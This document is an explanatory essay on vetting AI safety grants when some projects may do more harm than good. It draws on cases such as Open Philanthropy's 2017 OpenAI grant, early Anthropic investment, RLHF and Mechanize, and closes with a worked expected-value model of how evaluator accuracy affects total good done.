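# Vetting AI safety projects when some of them may do harm

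## What vetting is, and who decides which AI safety projects get money

AI safety is the research, policy work, training and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, whether because people misuse the systems or lose control of them. AI companies do part of this work themselves. Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of the rest, and someone has to choose which projects they fund. Vetting is the investigation of a single project before a funder makes that choice. In most kinds of charity, the investigator mainly wants to know whether the project will work. In AI safety, the investigator also has to consider whether a project that goes to plan could leave the world in more danger, for example by helping companies build stronger AI sooner.

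For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner picked Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks and forecasts AI progress, for a $200,000 grant to pilot a new benchmark, a standard set of problems for measuring what the best AI models can do. He was a "regrantor" for Manifund, a funding platform that gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to grant on their own judgment. Manifund's Richardson later reviewed the grant in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and had some ordinary complaints: the confidential proposal gave very little information, the sum was large for the programme, and Epoch already had big funders.

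Richardson's remaining complaint was about what would happen if the benchmark succeeded. Companies now improve their models partly by rewarding them for right answers, so they need hard problems with answers they can check, and a new benchmark may supply them. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had sole access to all but a held-out portion of it. Presumably OpenAI expected to gain something from it. Richardson thought that advancing AI capabilities (what the systems can do) raises the chance of a global catastrophe, but granted that informed people disagree. Richardson also could not tell from the proposal who would own the new benchmark. These concerns made Richardson less keen on the grant, but Richardson did not call it a mistake. More skill on Epoch's part would not have removed the doubt, since a better benchmark may also be better training material.

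### Projects and applications

Many kinds of projects ask for AI safety money. Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, or to see what is going on inside them. Policy groups draft standards and study proposed laws. Training programmes bring new people into the field through fellowships and courses. Advocates try to change what the public and politicians think, sometimes indirectly. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for press coverage of AI. Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the field's biggest grantmaker, sorts its grants by purpose rather than by type of work. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen) lists three purposes: making AI capabilities and risks more visible, building technical and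 legal safeguards, and increasing the number of people and institutions able to respond.

An application from 2023 shows what a grantmaker has to go on. Four researchers asked for money to spend six months testing "developmental interpretability", the idea that one can understand a neural network by studying the abrupt changes during its training. On Manifund they set out their goals, their track record and their other funding (none yet). The form also included the question "How could this project be actively harmful?" They answered that their work, like other research into the insides of neural networks, could accidentally speed up capabilities. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year and were less sure about later. They declined to describe how it might happen, and budgeted for a fellowship to study the danger. The answer is candid, and there may be good reasons to keep the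 details private, but it leaves the grantmaker with little to check.

The grantmaker then reads the applicants' earlier work, talks to people who know them, finds out what other funders plan to do, and judges what the project would change. Much of this is judgment about people. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and young organisations, gave $40,000 to the researcher Shahar Avin. Its *April 2019 grant recommendations* give two reasons: the fund liked Avin's past work, and several trusted people had recommended the grant. In a discussion of the fund's *April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund representative guessed that managers do an explicit rough calculation for only 5 to 20% of grants.

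Funders can make part of a grant conditional. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Some grants don't start with an application. Coefficient Giving renews and enlarges old grants, and increasingly it identifies a gap, recruits a founder and helps start the organisation. Starting organisations this way takes far more staff time per dollar, and the field is already short of grantmakers.

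### Terms for judging a project

The *expected value* of a project is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 10% chance of doing 50 units of good, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of +5. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm, its expected value is 5 − 6 = −1, and the funder would do better to keep the money.

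A grant's outcome is its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between the world with the grant and the world without it. Manifund's regrantors gave the developmental interpretability team about $143,000, its first research funding, and the team went on to found an organisation called Timaeus. Larger funders followed, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $500,000. Richardson thought the team would probably have found that later money even without the regrants. If so, the regrantors can take credit for helping the team start several months earlier and on a firmer footing, but not for everything Timaeus has done since. Likewise, refusing a dangerous project prevents little harm if another funder is about to fund it.

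The *sign* of a project is whether its total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). Even experienced people who know the field well can be unsure of it. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to invite proposals for measuring what language models can do in the real world. Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but still thought it worth doing because better measurements would give people warning and let governments and companies tie precautions to specific capabilities. Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reports that 47 senior people in the field were asked about the plan and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. The support was strong, although Cotra chose the sample and more than a third of respondents felt torn or found the question complicated.

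Oliver Habryka's reply is more useful than the totals. Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on what the money bought. A $5 million training run on a large variety of game environments seemed bad to Habryka, while smaller adjustments to existing models, for under $1 million or so, were probably good. Both would count as measuring AI capabilities. One proposal can therefore be good and another harmful even if both answer the same invitation, so a funder who has approved the topic still has to look at each proposal.

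The *negative tail* of a group of projects is the share of them that do harm, together with how much harm they do. If five grants in a hundred are harmful, and each does as much harm as ten ordinary successes do good, those five cancel the good done by fifty successes.

A *false positive* is a project that a funder paid for but should have refused. The Epoch benchmark would be one if it sped up dangerous systems more than it helped people prepare for them. A *false negative* is a project that a funder refused but should have paid for. The regrantors' first grant to Timaeus would have been one if they had turned it down and the research had proved valuable. A false positive wastes the grant money, and in a field where projects can backfire, it can also do harm. False negatives are harder to learn from, because a refused project often never happens and nobody finds out what it would have done.

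### Choosing a cause

Many donors start a level higher, with the choice of a cause, a broad problem area such as AI safety or global health. The usual method comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, and it scores each cause on three counts. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets already. The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a version in which the three multiply:

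good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle units cancel, leaving good per dollar. Suppose solving 1% of a problem is worth 50 units of good, and 1% more resources would solve another 0.1% of it. If the world spends $1 billion a year on the problem, an extra $1 million is a 0.1% increase and buys 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 units of good. If other donors double spending to $2 billion, the same $1 million buys 0.25 units, other things being equal.

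This is a sensible way to compare global health with AI safety, but it doesn't help a funder decide on a particular application. The tractability figure is an average over whatever the extra money would pay for, and an average of 0.5 could come from two projects worth 0.5 each, or from one worth +11 and another worth −10. The score already includes the harmful projects, which lower the average, but a funder who sees only the average can't tell which of the two to refuse.

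A problem's importance also increases the harm a project can do. With the numbers above, a project that sets the problem back by 0.02% does 1 unit of harm. If the problem were ten times as important, the cause would score ten times as high, and the same project would do 10 units of harm. A high score is therefore a reason to take more care over individual projects, though a donor might be tempted to take less.

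Open Philanthropy's early years show that a funder can judge a cause important without knowing which work in it would help. It entered the field in 2015, when few other philanthropists were there. Berger and Oehlsen justify the choice on the grounds that the stakes are enormous and companies have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety. Yet in 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its work on AI governance, could not say whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favouring countries with lower safety standards, or whether speeding up AI in general would be good or bad. Open Philanthropy responded by funding academic research, new institutions and training, and by backing people who disagreed with one another. That seems a reasonable way to spend money while learning, but it does not establish whether any particular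 grant does more good than harm.

### The money at the end of 2026

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It also advises dozens of other donors. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026 and has shortened its investigations. The other established funders are smaller and often support the same groups. The research organisation FAR.AI raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away a total of $2 million in 2025, according to Manifund's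 *Regranting in 2026*.

Much larger sums may be coming from AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money depended on two share listings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November. The Anthropic figures below are from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source of money | Size | Purpose | When it can move |
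|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2026 | about $1 billion | AI safety and governance | now |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (5% of its shares) | about $74 billion on November 23 | broad, largely undecided | no timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's matching gifts | about $76 billion at $95 a share | the employees' own choice of causes | mostly from spring 2027 |
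| Anthropic founders' pledges (80% of their equity) | $112 billion at the offering price | undecided | not legally binding; shares locked for up to a year |

These values change with the share price. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, according to Canelakes. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83 and about $82 billion at the first day's close of $97.17. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

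Not all the money in the table is for AI safety. Olson reports that Anthropic has said its safety research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving. One possible use is helping workers whose jobs AI affects. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities hoping for the employees' money work on causes from global health to animal welfare, and that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Existing donors also fund other causes. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving have committed $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

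But if even a tenth (an arbitrary fraction) of the employees' pledges and matching gifts went to AI safety, that would be $7.6 billion, or more than seven years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at the 2026 rate. The money could also shrink if AI shares crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of the field's older donors, including Moskovitz, are also heavily tied to AI, so a crash would hit most of the funders at once.

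Some of the new donors will know the field well, but many will lack both the time and the contacts to investigate the projects they are asked to support. Once they have chosen the cause, how much is it worth to them to have someone evaluate each project? What goes wrong if they give to anything labeled AI safety? If hundreds of them decide separately, how likely is one to fund a harmful project that all the others turned down? Can they bet on the rare project that does enormous good without also funding the one that ends in disaster?

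## Cases and estimates: can AI safety projects do more harm than good?

A funder only needs to look for harm if some AI safety projects cause any. Nobody has tested this directly, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the harm people fear most is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The evidence consists of a handful of disputed grants and investments, the opinions of grantmakers, and some rough estimates. It gives good reason to think that projects can backfire, but it doesn't support any particular figure for how many do.

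### How a project can backfire

Successful research can do harm by making AI more useful. Suppose a team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably. A company adopts the method, and its better product brings in customers and investors. The company spends their money on training a stronger model sooner than it otherwise would have. The method does make models more reliable, but it also leaves the world less time to prepare for the stronger model. The Epoch benchmark that worried Richardson would speed up AI development more directly, by giving companies hard problems to train on.

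Companies may also respond to better safety by taking more risk. If a new safeguard makes a model less dangerous, the model's developer may feel free to release a more powerful one. A safeguard could even prevent a small, frightening accident that would have prompted governments to act before a large one. Both effects are possible, but people can make the same arguments about almost any safety measure, including seat belts. A funder would want some evidence that a company behaves this way before refusing a grant on these grounds.

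Money and credibility can strengthen an AI company whatever its researchers discover. For example, a funder might support a company in the hope of making it more careful. The company would spend the money on staff and computing power, and could cite the funder's approval when recruiting people who worry about AI. As it grew, its rivals would see a new competitor and work faster.

Advocacy can use up goodwill that later efforts will need. For example, a group might campaign to slow AI down without saying exactly what it wants or how anyone would check that companies had complied. If the campaign makes enemies and politicians come to associate the whole subject with the group, people may already have made up their minds when someone offers a more careful proposal two years later. Supporters of broad campaigning answer that if the world is heading for disaster anyway, most changes ought to be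 improvements. That depends partly on how close other people are to agreeing on specific, checkable safety standards. A clumsy campaign can do much more damage when they are close than when they are getting nowhere.

Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics see the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI. It is hard to say whether bad advocacy caused the attacks, because an administration that wants fast AI development has reason to target the movement however tactfully its members argue.

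Weak work can do harm by crowding out better work. Once a group has money to work on a problem, other funders may assume that someone is dealing with it, and good researchers may join that group when they could have done something better. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked people who took risks on ambitious research that did not pan out, unless their efforts were likely to be actively harmful. A LessWrong user who posts as Buck commented that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute, was probably "pretty bad" for AI safety because of what its researchers could have done instead. Buck also thinks its air of ambition made the research worse.

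Suppose a researcher produces 2 units of good in interpretability and would have produced 5 elsewhere. The project then leaves the world 3 units worse off, even though its papers are all mildly useful. But if the researcher would otherwise have had a job unrelated to safety, the world is 2 units better off. Buck's verdict depends on which case is more common, and nobody seems to have counted them.

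The last common worry is that safety research may spread dangerous information. Safety researchers look for ways to break a model's safeguards, or test whether it can help someone make a weapon. Other defenders can't use the findings unless they are published, but publishing enough detail spares malicious readers the work of discovering them. Outsiders have difficulty studying this risk because the people with the best examples have good reason not to share them. The developmental interpretability team, for example, declined to describe how its research might go wrong.

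These routes have probably not mattered equally. In 2023 several people close to the Long-Term Future Fund discussed which capability advances had come out of the AI safety community. They largely agreed that the big ones came from people who set out to build capable AI, and that hardly any were side effects of safety research. DeepMind's founders, for example, were worried about safety and responded by starting an AI company, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to their first funder, Peter Thiel. One of the fund's managers guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that is only related to it. If that is anywhere near right, an ordinary safety project's accidental boost to capabilities will usually be small. The money and approval that safety-minded people have given to AI companies deserve a closer look.

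### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than two years old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy justified the grant mainly by this partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, though it also said that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial in itself. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

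The criticism started within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought the money mattered less to OpenAI than the endorsement, since by paying for a board seat, Open Philanthropy was accepting OpenAI as a legitimate AI safety venture.

The grant's $10 million a year was still equal to nearly a third of OpenAI's estimated 2017 expenses. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million. But its first backers had also pledged up to $1 billion, so the grant's effect depends on how much of that pledge OpenAI could have used.

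People argued about this in the forum thread *what happened to the openphil openai board seat*. One commenter, who had reviewed communications from 2016 and discussed the matter with Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively 0%. The commenter thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019, though the other early funders might have given more instead. If the first scenario is right, the grant delayed OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure, which is nearly the opposite of what the grant's critics say.

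Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a winner, a model impressive enough to attract much larger investors. Thirty million dollars buys 30 draws. If OpenAI had no other money, its chance of at least one winner would rise from zero to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If it could already afford 100 draws, the extra 30 would add about 9.5 percentage points. If it could afford 1,000, they would add about a thousandth of a point, because OpenAI would almost certainly have drawn a winner anyway. The first commenter thought this a bad analogy. In that commenter's experience on the board of another AI laboratory, investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress, so a laboratory with less money would have raised a bit less at a lower price and carried on. This seems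 a more realistic account of how startups raise money, but the $30 million could still have affected OpenAI's speed.

According to the commenter, Karnofsky made room on the board for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. That may have been valuable, but it is very hard to check. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 a board that included Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner and most of the others who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Some critics take this as proof that the influence was worth little. Others point out that for a few days the dismissal looked as if it might last, and that the mistake may have been how safety-minded people used and lost their seats, years after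 the grant.

A defender of the grant, writing in mid-2023, thought it quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made. The defender argued that making the AI race 0.001% faster would be an amazingly good trade if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic instinctively felt that even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% shift in focus would do good, but was unsure and open to persuasion. Neither had a way to convert a speed-up into an equivalent shift in focus. The defender also believed the true speed-up was much larger than 0.001%, and guessed that people from the effective altruism movement working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. Most of them would have worked there without the grant, and the defender thought their presence was probably good on balance. But if anything like three years is right, any part the grant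 played in sending people to OpenAI, or keeping them there, matters much more than the $30 million.

Another commenter saw vindication in OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. A sceptic replied that the computing power used in training had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be less than 0.1% of its 2027 total. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024.

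Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast, while acknowledging that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Karnofsky thought OpenAI had also set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place, but called the question "highly debatable". Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it would do a more thorough review at the end of the three years if it considered renewing the grant. It made no further grants to OpenAI, and people who later looked for a published review did not find one.

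Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been like in 2019 without the $30 million and without Karnofsky on its board. The money probably made little difference, since other people were willing to provide it. Open Philanthropy's approval was harder to replace, because few other funders could have vouched for OpenAI's concern about safety in the same way, but its effect is also the hardest to estimate.

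### Early investment in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, invested in its first funding round. Tallinn co-founded Skype, and his money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which has since collapsed. The investors received shares, so a judgment of whether their funding did good or harm has to consider how they used the proceeds as well as how Anthropic used the money.

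Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the returns on AI safety. One reason is that well-known AI founders raise money easily. If Tallinn had stayed out, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start and kept the profits. Tallinn also sees the investment as a kind of insurance, because shares in AI companies are worth most when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work needs the most money. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund did grow, from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

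The insurance argument holds only if the investment itself does little to speed up AI. Insuring a house does not usually make a fire more likely, but investing in AI might make the harm more likely. Tallinn is confident that Anthropic would have raised the same sum elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but is less sure about the investment's other effects. The names of safety-minded investors may have helped with early recruiting. At least one person declined to invest mainly for fear of signalling approval, and the same worry made Tallinn hesitate. In hindsight, Tallinn does not think the world would obviously be better without the investment, but allows that the difference may not be visible yet.

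One critic accepted, after some discussion, that venture capital could probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. But the critic argued that if the whole AI safety community had refused to support another company trying to build very powerful AI, Anthropic would have lost many of the people willing to work for it and defend it, and one more competitor might never have got started. The critic granted that this would also have alienated Anthropic's founders, and that the community would have lost its influence with them. Tallinn is considering the effect of one investor refusing, while the critic is considering a refusal by the whole community. The investors may have done harm together even if each was right that abstaining alone would achieve nothing.

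This argument matters more now that Anthropic has succeeded, because its success made possible the huge pledges by its founders and employees, some of which may go to AI safety. Someone who thinks Anthropic has made AI development safer would see these pledges as a second benefit. Williams (2026) takes the opposite view in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies. Both sides would need to know how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without competition from Anthropic. They might have moved more slowly, or just as fast but with less interest in safety.

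### Human feedback and Mechanize

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best candidate for real safety research that backfired. In 2017 Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system a goal that nobody knows how to write down. People compare pairs of the system's attempts and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to get high scores from that model. People worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals had an obvious reason to want such a method.

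Training with human feedback turned out to be very good for business. After its initial training, a language model continues text, and often responds to a question with more questions. OpenAI used human feedback and human-written examples to train its models to answer. In tests it reported in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a rush of investment and competition followed.

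One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought that the people who used the method to make language models commercially viable "did not do a good thing", but was unsure how much the AI safety community had contributed. Christiano argued in 2023 that the work had been good on balance. He thought the method was a reasonable first step towards techniques that could supervise stronger systems, and that companies had other ways to make their models useful. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, and that progress would have been more abrupt once someone demonstrated those abilities.

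The dispute is mostly about how long the rest of the industry would have taken to release something like ChatGPT without this research. Fine-tuning a model on written examples of good answers is a simpler method that gets part of the way there. If another company would have released something similar six months later, the world lost at most about six months because of the research, and safety researchers gained a tool that they still build on. If it would have taken three years, the critics have a much stronger case. The shorter delay seems more plausible because the industry was already spending heavily on language models, but we can't observe what would have happened without the research.

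Epoch AI had received much of its money from funders who were worried about AI risk and wanted to know how fast AI was progressing. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, started Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do jobs. Its declared aim is to automate the whole economy. Some people in AI safety were angry because philanthropic money had helped build the founders' expertise and reputations, which the founders were now using to speed up AI.

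A funder who had read every Epoch report in advance would not have found this problem. The reports could be accurate and useful to governments while the funder was also paying for the early careers of people who thought faster automation was a good thing. Talking to the researchers about their views might have revealed more. Even without Epoch, Mechanize's founders might have ended up in similar work, because they had skills that any AI company would pay for. Other companies also sell training environments, so some of what Mechanize does would have happened anyway. Epoch still does the work its funders wanted, so this case does not show whether it was a bad investment overall.

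### Safety jobs inside AI companies

Many grants in AI safety pay for training, and many of the people they train go to work for AI companies. Whether those grants do more good than harm therefore depends partly on whether safety work inside the companies does good, and experienced people disagree about that. Joe Carlsmith announced his own move to an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about the danger of AI systems that seek power and led the team that investigated the organisation's main assumptions about AI. He left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, including the document that describes how they should behave.

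One argument for this kind of work is that somebody will decide how Claude behaves, and it may as well be someone who has thought for years about how such systems could go wrong. Outsiders can publish better training methods, but only a company's own staff can use them on its strongest models before release.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, made the opposite appeal in October 2026. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. For a long time, Bengio played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. ChatGPT made that belief too hard to keep up. His account shows how an honest and very able scientist can misjudge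 for years whether his own work does good or harm. By itself, it does not show that people now at the companies are making the same mistake, because a person can have a motive to believe something that is true.

In 2023, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund thought safety work at the big AI companies was good or even great, but that the case for it was not robust and reasonable people could disagree. Much depended on "safety-washing", in which a company uses its safety staff mainly to look responsible. The grantmaker was fairly opposed to taking other jobs at these companies, because they advance capabilities directly, and found it frightening how such workplaces can distort people's beliefs.

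Refusing to fund outside work can also push people into AI companies. Another manager at the fund knew of people who were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic because they wanted a fairly secure job somewhere near safety and could find nothing else. This manager suspected that grants would have made many of the applicants the fund couldn't afford to support less likely to join a company. To judge a training programme, then, a funder would need to know how many graduates go to AI companies, what they would have done without the programme, and who would have filled their posts. An ordinary engineer would probably have taken an engineering job, while the company might have given a safety job to someone less careful or dropped the post.

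### What grantmakers think the odds are

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes Muehlhauser's doubts about whether tighter regulation or faster AI progress would be good or bad, and calls this "sign uncertainty". A funder with this problem may know how to reach a goal, such as a new law, without knowing whether reaching it would be good.

Muehlhauser gives an example with invented numbers. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If a third of the failures instead did 100 units of harm, the grant would have a 20% chance of doing harm and a 40% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value would fall by half, to 40 − 20 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000, even though it would still be twice as likely to do good as harm. If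 the possible harm were 200 units, the expected value would be zero.

The second version of the grant may still be worth making, but funders usually want a minimum amount of good per dollar, and a grant that loses half its value can easily fall below that. Open Philanthropy said this happened often with goals in AI governance and less often with its technical alignment grants. That is a funder's impression of its own work, and its critics might say it was too relaxed about technical research, but it fits what the fund managers said about where the big capability advances came from.

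The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who took the middle position on company jobs personally doubted that any action meant to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60% or 70% probability of being net positive. A would-be donor had offered the fund $300,000 to $400,000 if they could stop worrying that AI safety was a front for advancing capabilities. The grantmaker replied that no one could truthfully promise that the fund was definitely net positive.

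The estimate comes mostly from reasoning about how such projects work, not from counting past results. A project to persuade one senator to back one bill depends on many steps. The bill has to pass, companies have to obey it, and obeying it has to make AI safer. Being wrong about any of these can turn a benefit into a harm. The fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants, and the grantmaker asked readers not to take the exact percentages seriously. Ten more years of thought could not raise the probability much above 90%, but almost any figure from slightly over 50% to about 90% seemed defensible.

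If good and bad outcomes are about the same size, the average project is worth about twice as much at the top of the grantmaker's "70%? 60%?" range as at the bottom. A project with probability *p* of gaining 1 unit and 1 − *p* of losing 1 has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, which is 0.4 units at 70%, 0.2 at 60% and zero at 50%. In practice the outcomes will differ in size, so a project that is 60% likely to help can be an excellent bet or a terrible one. The grantmaker still thought the work was worth doing.

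Many small bets of this kind can add up to something fairly safe if they are independent. If a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a 65% chance of +1 and a 35% chance of −1, the expected total is +30 and the chance of a negative total is less than one in a thousand. The grantmaker also compared grants to repeated coin flips, then explained why the comparison makes grantmaking look safer than it is. One very harmful grant can cancel out all the others; in this example, a single loss of 40 units would usually be enough. The grants may also share an assumption, such as that bringing more people into AI safety makes AI safer. If one shared assumption settled every outcome, the grants would all succeed or fail together, and the chance of a negative total would be 35%. A funder may also make too few important grants for luck to even out. The grantmaker's gut feeling was that the outcomes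 are highly but not perfectly correlated, and that a few of them may well dominate the rest.

Someone less worried in the same discussion listed eight ways a grant for alignment research could backfire, but still supported funding such research. They argued that if nobody worked on alignment, capabilities would almost certainly outpace it. Safety research might bring a dangerous system somewhat sooner, but they found it hard to see how it would predictably make such a system more likely in the end. This is a strong argument for the research as a whole, but it is much less reassuring about a particular project, which could be an exception.

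### How much projects differ in value

Global health is one of the few areas of charity where people have measured how much the value of different work varies. In 2013 the philosopher Toby Ord looked at 108 health interventions from a large international cost-benefit comparison. For $1,000, the worst intervention saved 0.02 disability-adjusted life years (roughly, years of healthy life), the median about 5, and the best about 300. Per dollar, the best therefore did about 60 times as much good as the median and 15,000 times as much as the worst.

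Ord's figures compare types of treatment, such as a drug or a vaccine, not the charities that provide them. Errors also widen the spread, because some of the top interventions have estimates that are too high by accident. In 2011 GiveWell found mistakes in the same data that made one kind of deworming look about a hundred times as cost-effective as it should have. The true spread is probably narrower than Ord's, but it would have to be far narrower for the choice of treatment not to matter.

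There is nothing comparable for AI safety. Health researchers can compare deaths in places with and without a programme, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model for comparing causes that includes the chance that work on existential risk backfires. The model helps show how a conclusion changes with the assumptions, but someone has to guess the chance of backfiring. Muehlhauser's 20% chance of harm is only an illustration. The estimate that safety-minded staff brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years is one person's opinion, and the range is wide.

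Muehlhauser gives a historical example of how much good the best projects can do. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up and had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. A task force on the danger, funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, briefed the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. A law followed within weeks, and by 2013 the programme it created had helped to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Few grants of any kind can have done so much good per dollar. But the senators and their staff turned out to have been working on a similar scheme already, so the foundations may have caused the programme, improved it, or only brought it forward by a few months.

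All 108 health interventions in Ord's data did some good, so a donor who picked one at random would at worst have wasted money. Some AI safety projects, by contrast, plausibly do more harm than good, and nobody knows how harmful the worst ones are.

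## Theory: what evaluating a project is worth, compared with choosing a cause

Nobody has measured how much good or harm AI safety projects do. A funder can still calculate how the value of vetting depends on those amounts, using a hypothetical set of projects and an evaluator with a known error rate.

Suppose 100 projects of equal cost ask for money. Ten would do 20 units of good each, sixty would achieve nothing, and thirty would do 5 units of harm each. Call this the example pool. Funding the whole pool would do 10 × 20 − 30 × 5 = 50 units of net good, an average of 0.5 units per project.

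An evaluator looks at every project and accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the others. This evaluator can't tell a harmless failure from a harmful project, so 30% of each get through.

| Kind of project | Number | Value of each | Number accepted | Total value of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | +20 | 8 | +160 |
| No effect | 60 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Harmful | 30 | −5 | 9 | −45 |
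| Whole pool | 100 | +0.5 on average | 35 | +115 |

Vetting raises the total from 50 to 115 units, or from 0.5 to 1.15 per project considered, because the evaluator rejects 21 harmful projects and only two good ones. Only 35 projects get money, so the total is about 3.3 units per project funded. The funded projects still include more harmful ones than good ones, and about half achieve nothing.

### Scarce money and abundant money

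Now suppose the thirty harmful projects would achieve nothing instead of doing harm. Funding everything does 200 units of good, and funding only the accepted projects does 160. If the funder can afford all 100 projects, vetting lowers the value per project considered from 2.0 to 1.6, because refusing a project that does nothing gains nothing and two of the refusals are mistakes. A sensible funder would therefore ignore the refusals.

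The result is different if the funder can afford only 35 projects. Funding 35 at random does 35 × 2 = 70 units of good on average, and funding the 35 the evaluator picks does 160. Vetting more than doubles the total here even though none of the projects is harmful.

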